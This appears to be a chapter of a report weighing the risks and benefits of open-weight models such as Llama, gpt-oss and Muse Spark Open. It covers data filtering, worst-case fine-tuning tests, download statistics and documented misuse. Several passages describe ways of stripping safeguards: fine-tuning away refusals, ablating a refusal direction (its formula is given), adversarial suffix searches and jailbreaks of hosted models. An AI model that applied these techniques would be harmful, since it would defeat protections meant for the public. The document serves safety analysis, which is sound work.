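People who have a model's weights can remove its safety training. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are harder to undo, and the most promising so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They listed terms common in writing about biological threats, and a program flagged every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training data. For the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document. For another, they used a small language model in the last stage of training to check the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The checking took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

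The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons work but harmless in itself. A test-taker can score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

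The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the same subjects. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP material cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they guess an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble suitable data.

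Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. They add that if a search can find the information, a person could usually find it without the model.

They also tried circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material and leaves the rest alone. It stopped the models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But circuit breaking on its own quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a business could do without meaning to weaken the safeguards. The filtered models kept their protection after the same fine-tuning. None of the defences withstood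 an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The team had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the biology documents with errors in them, hoping that a model taught false information would be harder to correct than one that lacked the information. The idea failed, and training on the rewritten text often raised the filtered models' test scores instead.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Removing toxic text from training data did not consistently make models harder to misuse, which offers some support for Meta's decision to leave such text in Llama 2's data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs little specific knowledge to be abusive, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a developer can remove.

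OpenAI tried a milder form of filtering, with little apparent effect. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. They found no clear difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The remaining biology text may have been enough for gpt-oss to learn from.

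*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still ranks careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Meta filters its training data, but the benefit depends on how thorough the filtering is. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers, including Meta, had published about filtering by August 2025 and found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

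### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They argued that developers who measure how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests are testing the wrong model, because a determined attacker will change it. They cite the Llama 3 paper as an example of this common practice. The criticism is a little unfair because Meta's hacking study used a version without moderation, though Meta did not train that version to be better at hacking.

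OpenAI did train its model for this. It imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. It produced versions of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two sizes, that no longer refused harmful requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared them with o3, a hosted model that it had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

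On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the estimated expert score of about 20 per cent. A developer who tested only the released version could easily have mistaken its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

The altered model was still not far ahead of models people could already use. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Training for hacking barely helped. The model could not break through any of five simulated networks without hints, and the team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level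 hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released the model.

This was a sound basis for an irreversible decision because the conclusion did not depend on refusals that other people could remove. But it assumed that OpenAI had found roughly the worst an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have, since their training sets were small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try adding the filtered documents back to the training data. Their comparison of gpt-oss with other open models probably erred on the side of caution. They had not given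 the other models the same hostile training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous.

They also warn against judging a release only by its marginal risk. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. No single release looks important, but ten releases add up to 30 points, and nobody can take any of them back.

### The safety training of Muse Spark Open

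Meta had a harder case to make in October 2026. OpenAI had argued that gpt-oss was not capable enough to be very dangerous, even in the wrong hands. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on the hosted model of April 2026, judged that the model's chemical and biological abilities probably reached Meta's "high risk" category before safeguards. Meta launched the model because it had added several layers of protection. In July, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again relied on such layers to bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower". OpenAI and Meta define their categories differently, so gpt-oss and Muse Spark may have been closer than these labels suggest. Even so, an argument that relies on safeguards is much weaker when anyone can try to remove them.

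Riley reports that Meta made Muse Spark Open by adding safety training to Muse Spark 1.2, which it had hosted since August. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta says this training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta still advises people to add guardrails suited to their own use.

The model presumably had to learn to refuse some requests that a filter on Meta's servers would otherwise have caught. That should protect people who install it without any filter and deter casual misuse. The safety training also seems to have reduced the model's capability only slightly. Lambert thinks the model performed less well than the newer Muse Spark 1.3 because it was based on version 1.2, not because the training had broken it, as some observers suspected. If so, the training took only one point off its score on an index that combines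 several capability tests.

Extra refusals are much less effective against someone willing to retrain the model, and Meta wanted people to retrain it. On the day of the release, PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to want a model's weights, but even when well meant, it can weaken safety training. The model's size offers some protection, since few people have the hardware to retrain it, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

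Meta announced that the model had shown "strong safeguards" and met its safety framework's thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report. In the announcement, Meta did not mention a test like OpenAI's, in which the developer removes the refusals and trains the model to do harm. Meta may have run one. If so, outsiders would learn more from the result than from any refusal rate, because it would show what they might face once the refusals were gone. No one seems to have published an independent test of the extra safety training yet, although anyone with enough hardware could run one.

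Meta wrote that the protections on the hosted Muse Spark had to evolve as its models improved, and that "this work will never be done". Once people downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, Meta could no longer update the protections in those copies.

### Hosting first, and how long it keeps control

Meta did at least host Muse Spark before publishing it. A developer that hosts a model first can still release the weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a formal version of this approach, with tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety. In the example above, a developer that hosted its model for six months before publishing the weights would have fixed the fault from day 30 before anyone could download the model.

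Muse Spark 1.2 was a hosted model for about two months, which is long enough for many ordinary faults to appear. But users reached it through Meta's filters, and some faults may appear only without them. A hosted trial also reveals little about what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, so it cannot replace a worst-case test. Giving the weights to a small group first does not help either if one member passes them on, as happened with LLaMA.

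Supporters of openness also doubt that hosting keeps a developer in control for long. Competitors can copy much of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against this, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Thieves may also steal the weights. Even without copying or theft, rivals catch up. In November 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so withholding a model may only delay the day when anyone can download one as good.

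Delaying release still has some value. A host can limit customers who send suspicious numbers of requests, and a distilled copy is a new model that may lack some of the original's abilities. The developer can also use the delay to repair faults in its model. And if defences improve while a model's weights stay the same, as supporters of open release argue, publishing the weights a year later should reduce the harm they do.

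## Downloads, derived models and research built on Llama

The main argument for giving up control of a model is that many more people can then use and study it. Meta has mostly measured this benefit in downloads. It counted more than 600 million for Llama by November 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and 650 million by December, according to Thurrott's *Meta Announces 1 Billion Downloads for its Open-Source Llama AI Models*. Meta announced a billion in March 2025. At its LlamaCon developer conference at the end of April, it announced 1.2 billion, according to All Global News' *Meta Llama AI Models Downloaded 1.2 Billion Times*.

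Meta's *Celebrating 1 Billion Downloads of Llama* (2025) gives three examples of how people used the models. Spotify used Llama to explain its music recommendations, a start-up used it to fill in government forms for company sales, and a hackathon team used it to build a guide to street art in Austin. Meta did not explain how it counted the downloads or how many people and companies made them.

### What a download count measures

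Most independent figures come from Hugging Face. A model there usually consists of several files, so the site counts requests for just one, by default a small settings file. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts as a download, even one that only asks for details about it. The site can therefore record a download when nobody has received any weights.

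Much of this traffic is automatic. A test server that loads a Llama model from Hugging Face every hour adds 8,760 downloads a year, even if no one reads the model's answers, while a bank that downloads the same model once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds only one download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example involving OPT, one of Meta's older models. Automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, keep downloading the smallest version of OPT, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

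The count also leaves out copies on other sites, such as China's ModelScope, and everyone who uses a model through a hosting company. It credits repackaged copies to whoever uploaded them. A compressed version of Llama 3.2, uploaded by an account other than Meta's, was among the ten most downloaded new models in the year to August 2025, with about 1 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in such repackaging together accounted for more than 22 per cent of downloads.

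### How Llama lost its lead

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most useful download count for comparing Llama with its rivals. It follows about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, using historical Hugging Face data that starts in November 2023 and its own daily records from July 2025. Llama led until September 2025, when Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed it with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026 Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million.

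These totals are far below Meta's. In March 2025, when Meta's total reached a billion, Lambert and Brand counted only 177 million downloads for all the American models they followed. Their count starts after Llama 2's first months and covers a single site. Lambert and Brand (2025) explain in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* that they also removed sudden spikes from the older data, because some models had gained more than 10 million downloads in ways that looked wrong. Without knowing Meta's method, nobody outside the company can tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

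The exact month Qwen took the lead is also uncertain, because Lambert and Brand did not filter the data after July 2025 and Qwen's lead that September was only half a per cent. A few spikes could have moved the date, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 466 million by the following March.

Derived models show the shift from Llama to Qwen earlier than cumulative downloads do, because cumulative downloads still include those from Llama's best years. Lambert and Brand counted new models that had more than five downloads and whose uploaders had named the model they started from. Llama's share of these rose from 25 per cent in November 2023 to a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024, then fell to 11 per cent by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's lead to June 2024, but they attribute that month's jump mostly to spam,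 and Llama's share peaked two months later. A better date for the start of the shift is September 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen 2.5.

Longpre and colleagues found a similar result with a stricter method. They counted at most one download per user per day, to reduce automatic repeats, and included image and speech models as well as language models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent. Most of the rest went to models from individuals and international groups.

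Llama's fall was steepest on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Its share of the text that open models processed there fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to a recorded zero by August. The zero means that no Llama model was among that month's ten most used open models, the only ones for which OpenRouter supplied data. Longpre and colleagues consider the service a poor guide to overall use because its users and selection of models are limited.

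Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in roughly the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) exaggerates the difference by comparing the same Meta figure with Alibaba's claim of 3 billion, which CCPIT explains is a cumulative total that includes other platforms.

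Counts of derived models vary just as much with the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged "Qwen". In August it counted 151,448, 4.7 times the number for Llama, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. This implies about 32,000 models derived from Llama, which fits the "tens of thousands" that Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, claimed at LlamaCon.

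Qwen rose partly because of the quality of the Chinese models and partly because of their size. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights receive about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Alibaba kept releasing new models that small, but the smallest Llama 4 model had 109 billion weights, so it could not replace the small Llama models that most people were downloading.

### Old versions after newer ones appear

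Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. The totals below add up the Llama models on those lists.

| Version | Released | Models in a top ten | Their downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 3 | 51.6 million |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 4 | 93.8 million |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 4 | 198.5 million |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 4 | 180.9 million |
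| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 1 | 11.9 million |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 0 | – |

Scout would have needed about 3.5 million downloads to appear in its class, and Maverick about 3.8 million. Llama 3.1 405B, which is about as large as Maverick and nine months older, had 20.6 million.

Older models have had longer to collect downloads, so these totals don't prove that people still use them. Growth after Llama 4's release is better evidence. Lambert and Brand's total for Llama rose by 152 million between September 2025 and March 2026, or about 25 million a month, and Llama 4 can account for only a small part of that. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), who filtered their data less heavily, found more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 during 2025. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family at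 the end of that year, although Meta had stopped updating it.

The continued downloads of older Llama models are unusual, since interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. Some must come from scripts that nobody has changed. Others probably come from people with good reasons to keep using the older models, such as a developer whose computer cannot run Llama 4 Scout or a researcher repeating an earlier experiment.

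If Meta had fixed a fault only in Llama 4, most people downloading Llama a year later would still have received a model with the fault, whatever their reasons for choosing an earlier one. Meta could have reached more of them by publishing corrected versions of the small models.

### Research that needed the weights

Researchers have stayed with Llama longer than other developers have. Keenable's *Llama remains research’s dominant open model* searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers posted between December 2022 and August 2026 and found 5,649 that mention Llama. The share of papers mentioning it peaked at 2.66 per cent at the end of 2024 and was 1.92 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, still ahead of Qwen at 1.30 per cent. These counts are an imperfect measure of use, because some papers may mention Llama without using it and many that use it name it only in the body.

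Much of this work needs only a model's answers. XSTest, for example, could have measured Llama 2's false refusals through a chat window. Work on what happens inside a model usually needs access to its weights.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, wanted to find out how chat models decide to refuse. As a model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The team averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, r, is a direction in the space of possible activations. They then removed that direction from every activation x as the model ran:

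x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, with little effect on most of their other abilities. When the team added r instead, the models refused harmless requests. The result held for 13 chat models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Researchers could not have run this experiment through an ordinary hosted interface, which returns text and does not let customers read or change activations. A developer could build an interface that does, allowing such experiments without giving away the weights. But the finding also shows a drawback of releasing weights, because anyone who has them can use it to remove refusals cheaply, without fine-tuning.

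Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed model weights for only part of their work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the weights to search for strings of odd-looking text that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. At each step, they calculated which changes to the string were most likely to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. They ran the search on Llama 2-Chat and on Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had made by fine-tuning the first LLaMA.

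They then tried strings found on Vicuna against hosted models, which required only the hosted interfaces. The strings worked for most of the harmful requests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but for only about 2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. Companies that kept their weights private thus learned of a weakness from work on open-weight models. This method needed open weights to find the strings, but researchers have since found ways to search for attacks using only a model's answers.

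A third study suggests that a hosted fine-tuning service can sometimes substitute almost entirely for access to a model's weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5, the latter through OpenAI's paid service. Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and removed most of its refusals. Ordinary training data with no harmful content also weakened both models' safety training, though less severely. OpenAI could respond by screening the data customers submit for fine-tuning.

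Open weights also help researchers because they do not change. A team can return to Llama 2 years after an experiment and repeat it, whereas the provider of a hosted model may have altered or retired it. But researchers cannot tell from the weights alone how a model acquired a behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to test the effect of removing documents from the training data. Llama would have been a poor substitute because Meta's account of its data is incomplete.

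### Whether another model would have served

Download totals can't show how much Llama added, because they include downloads by people who would otherwise have used a different open model as well as by people who would have had none. The movement of developers between models gives some indication. In December 2023, five months after Llama 2 came out, 57 per cent of new derived models were based on models from the French company Mistral, so many developers evidently found it easy to switch. Arditi and colleagues found the same refusal mechanism in models from Alibaba, Google and the Chinese company 01.AI as in Llama, so they could have discovered it without Llama, at least by 2024.

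Lambert finds that Western open models get much more use than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. Without Llama, some organisations that avoid Chinese models might have chosen a weaker Western model or paid for a hosted service instead.

Without Llama, the alternatives to it might also have been worse or arrived later. Two of Mistral's founders had worked on the first LLaMA at Meta, and Alibaba's team wrote in its technical report on the original Qwen models that it had adopted LLaMA's training approach. Meta therefore deserves some credit for models that later drew users away from Llama. But Alibaba could have learned that approach from the LLaMA paper, which Meta could have published without releasing any weights.

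Llama probably mattered most in 2023, when researchers had few good models to choose from. Later releases still saved people money and gave them more choice, but by then a team that lost access to Llama could usually have switched to another model.

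## Reported misuse of Llama models

Since 2024, investigators have linked Llama models to military research in China, a Russian propaganda network, a planned surveillance tool, sexual role-play services and chatbots for criminals. These cases leave little doubt that people got around Meta's safety training and ignored its licence. It is much less clear how much damage they did, or how much of it depended on Llama. Many people who misused Llama could have used another model, as could many who benefited from it.

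### How investigators identify the model

Text from a language model usually doesn't show which model wrote it. The provider of a hosted model can check its own records, but when someone runs a private copy, investigators need something the user has published or left exposed.

Published research is the best evidence because researchers who adapt a model normally name it and describe what they did to it. But a paper rarely shows whether anyone used the adapted model in practice, and its authors have reasons to make it sound effective.

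Exposed servers are nearly as good for identifying a model. Many people run open-weight models with free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp. If the owner sets one up carelessly, anyone on the internet can find out which models are on the server, but seldom who owns it or what they do with it. Both programs take their names from Llama but run models from many companies, which has confused some accounts of misuse.

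Code that names a model shows what the programmer meant to use, although the program may never have run. Some operators say which model they use, which is fairly convincing when they have nothing to gain from lying, but someone advertising a criminal chatbot may want it to sound better than it is. The weakest evidence is a stray sentence that a model left in a published article, such as a refusal or a mention of its training cutoff. Such a sentence usually fits several models, and models often get their own cutoff dates wrong.

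### Military research in China

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers. Some worked for institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The team had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions for commanders.

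ChatBIT was clearly built on a Llama model, but which one is uncertain. Pomfret and Pang say it was Llama 2. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, says the same, but he describes a model that Meta introduced in February 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens, which fits the first LLaMA. If the team used the older model, it may have obtained it through the leak, and Meta's later decision to open Llama 2 played no part in ChatBIT's development.

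The reports also make ChatBIT sound stronger than it probably was. According to Reuters, it outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Cheung traces that rating to Vicuna, a chatbot other researchers had built on LLaMA. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on two automatic measures that compare a model's answer with a reference text, and on some sample questions about military subjects. Those results don't show that it was close to GPT-4 in general. The paper did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. According to *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military AI by the American security company Recorded Future, the paper also warned that current language models made up too much for direct use in this kind of intelligence work.

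Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. A spokesperson added that the role of a "single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. Joelle Pineau called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that other models learn from. Her comparison was a little unfair, because models learn from trillions of tokens during their original training, which Meta had already done for the researchers. Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 2-Chat had begun with fewer than 100,000 examples.

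Cheung found similar papers. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan radar jamming in a simulation and reported scores 25 to 31 per cent higher. A team at Norinco, an arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in training exercises. Police in the city of Yueqing were studying how such models might summarise and sort incident reports. Cheung's examples are studies and simulations, although he describes Llama models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare and concludes that they are improving China's defences.

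ChatBIT broke Meta's ban on military use. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that in the same month that Reuters described ChatBIT, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies use Llama for defence. The objection to ChatBIT is therefore mostly about which country's military it was for.

### A surveillance tool that surfaced in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. The operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would collect posts from X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites and search them for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to protest about human rights in China. According to the pitches, the tool passed its findings to the Chinese authorities.

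One operator also asked ChatGPT to correct code that seemed to belong to the tool. The code most often named the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. OpenAI could not confirm the sales pitches or see whether anyone had deployed the code. Its full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), says only that the group appeared to have "used, or attempted to use" the American models. Nover, in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, dropped that qualification and stated that the program was built on Llama. That may be true, but the evidence is a model's name in some code. OpenAI identified nobody harmed by the tool.

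OpenAI learned of the tool only because its makers asked a hosted model to help correct the code. OpenAI would not have seen the request if they had used a model running on their own computer.

### CopyCop's fake news sites

The most substantial case of actual use is CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, 2025) attributes more than 300 websites to it in that year alone. Most pose as local news outlets in countries such as the United States, France, Germany and Canada, and they publish false stories meant to weaken support for Ukraine. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. Dougan had earlier admitted owning some of the network's sites but denied they were part of a Russian operation, according to Recorded Future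 (2024).

Several clues together make a good case that the model belongs to the Llama family, though none would be enough alone. At a public discussion in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan spoke of an "uncensored" version of Llama and said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to train models on. In a French television interview, he showed a script that starts Ollama. Published articles also contained stray remarks from the model, one of which gave January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff.

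The exact version is less certain. Recorded Future suggests two uncensored models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, partly because they are popular. At one point it calls the base model Llama 3.1, but both candidates have Llama 3 in their names.

Llama's contribution to the network's influence is also unclear. Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact significant and says its false stories regularly spread across several social media platforms. But those stories mostly relied on deepfakes, forged documents and fake interviews, and friendly influencers promoted them. The network used the language model mainly to rewrite articles from real news outlets so that its sites looked active. Of 35 American-themed sites, only six had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media, while the rest only republished rewritten news.

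Llama did this job poorly, and some articles went online with the model's requests for clearer instructions still in them. Recorded Future suspects that removing the model's refusals also made it worse at following instructions. Even poorly written articles that no person reads could still influence other companies' AI models, which may take them in during training or web searches. Dougan has spoken openly of influencing AI models in this way.

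### Servers left open to the internet

In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) searched for publicly accessible llama.cpp servers. It found about 400 at a time, of which 117 let strangers read what users had typed. Most were idle or running simple tests, but three were running long erotic role-plays. UpGuard watched the two busiest for 24 hours and collected 952 messages from 108 different scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved fictional children, and UpGuard considered this content repellent and possibly illegal.

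The three servers ran different models, and UpGuard does not say which of them derive from Llama. One model has "L3.3" in its name, which suggests Llama 3.3, and another has 70 billion weights, a standard Llama size. The third has 72 billion, a size of Alibaba's Qwen. If the name and sizes are reliable clues, at least one of the two busiest servers ran a Llama derivative. The AI Incident Database lists Meta and LLaMA as implicated in the case, but the program's name alone would not justify listing them.

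*Silent Brothers*, a much larger survey, followed in January 2026. SentinelOne, another security company, and Censys, which scans the internet, found 175,108 machines running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Llama was the most common model family by every measure, ahead of Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2.

At least 201 of the machines, about 0.1 per cent of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could see such instructions on only some machines, so the true number is higher. SentinelOne does not say how many of the 201 ran Llama.

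The survey mostly shows an opportunity for crime. Someone who finds an open machine can use it to write spam or scam messages without a provider monitoring the use, while the owner pays for the electricity. Reuters wrote of "potentially illicit" uses, but a machine-written summary on the OECD's website, *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), stated that hackers were exploiting thousands of models, including Llama, for scams, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. SentinelOne's own account does not establish that this was happening.

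### Chatbots for criminals

Some people have packaged Llama derivatives as services for criminals. The security company Cato Networks (2025) described Nytheon AI, a set of uncensored chatbots on the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. According to SC Media, Nytheon's main text service ran on a derivative of Llama 3.2 that a hobbyist had made for fiction and role-play. Its image service also used Llama 3.2, but its translation and summary service used Google's Gemma 3.

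OnionGPT is a simpler service on the dark web. Its operator told the Daily Dot that it used an uncensored derivative of Llama 3.1 and had given more than 5,000 answers. The only evidence for either claim is the operator's word. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* shows an advertisement for OnionGPT on a hacking forum, so the service was at least being marketed to people who might misuse it. The advertisement doesn't show what customers did with the answers, and some who asked about hacking may only have been curious.

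WormGPT is probably the most famous name in this trade, but the versions that Cato Networks examined in 2025 ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral rather than Llama, according to Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models*. Grok was a hosted model, and the sellers had found instructions that bypassed its safeguards.

### What the users could have done without Llama

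To judge Meta's releases, it helps to know what the people reported to have misused Llama would have done if Meta had kept its weights private. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, the additional risk that open models create. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out, and assesses how much risk and what defences already existed. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and sets out the remaining uncertainties.

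This method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for that. They found a considerable one in fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made far easier for amateurs to produce. Applied to ChatBIT and CopyCop, the six steps give roughly this result:

| Step | ChatBIT | CopyCop |
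|---|---|---|
| Threat | Army researchers build a tool to analyse public information | A state-backed operator fills fake news sites with text |
| Existing risk | Analysts already did this work, with other software | The network used language models before Llama 3 came out |
| Existing defences | Few, because the information is public | Fact-checking, exposure of the sites, account bans by AI companies |
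| Evidence of added risk | Better test answers than Vicuna; no proof of use | Freedom from account bans; little sign of better propaganda |
| Ease of defence | Withholding one model does little if others are available | Exposing the sites works whichever model wrote the text |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the army used it in secret | How much the bulk text adds to the network's reach |

Recorded Future concluded that the Chinese military and defence industry had very likely also built intelligence tools on models other than Llama. These included Chinese models from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, and foreign ones from OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project. The military turned quickly to DeepSeek, a strong Chinese model, when it appeared. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of military procurement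 documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters counted a dozen military tenders in 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

Llama may still have saved the ChatBIT team some time, since there were fewer good Chinese models when the project began. Qwen, one of the alternatives, was also influenced by Llama. Llama's advantage is clearer when it is compared only with hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open models is that a hospital or bank can use them without sending confidential data to another company. An army with secret records has the same need, but other open models could also have met it.

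CopyCop had even less need of Llama. Recorded Future first noticed the network using language models in early March 2024, according to The Next Web's *LLMs have become a weapon of information warfare* (2024), and Meta did not release Llama 3 until April. The network was then publishing more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. By that time Dougan could also have run a model from Mistral on his own server. With any open model, no American company could close his account or change the model's behaviour.

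A separate network of political bots on X illustrates how easily propagandists can switch models. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified at least 686 accounts that used language models to reply to real people's posts before the American elections. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports that the operators began with ChatGPT and moved in June to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions. Dolphin is a name for uncensored versions of several companies' models, so its use alone doesn't show that the operators used Llama. The move probably made the operation harder to shut down, but few people engaged with the posts.

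In both cases in the table, Llama's marginal risk looks small, and the marginal risk of open models as a group looks somewhat larger. In their study of gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers warned of this pattern, in which each release adds little risk but the total keeps growing.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Some of the group, including Pineau and people from Hugging Face, GitHub and the Open Source Initiative, had an interest in openness, although many of the others were academics. The more serious difficulty is that the method requires evidence of added harm. They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all the steps, and people who run models in private are unlikely to supply the missing evidence.

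### How much a short list of cases proves

The record can be read as reassuring, because after more than three years with Llama weights in circulation, the documented harms are mostly familiar ones. Propaganda, police states and obscene material all existed before language models, and none of these cases involves a death or an attack on a power station. Reports about Llama do not describe the surge in personalised scams that some people predicted in 2023.

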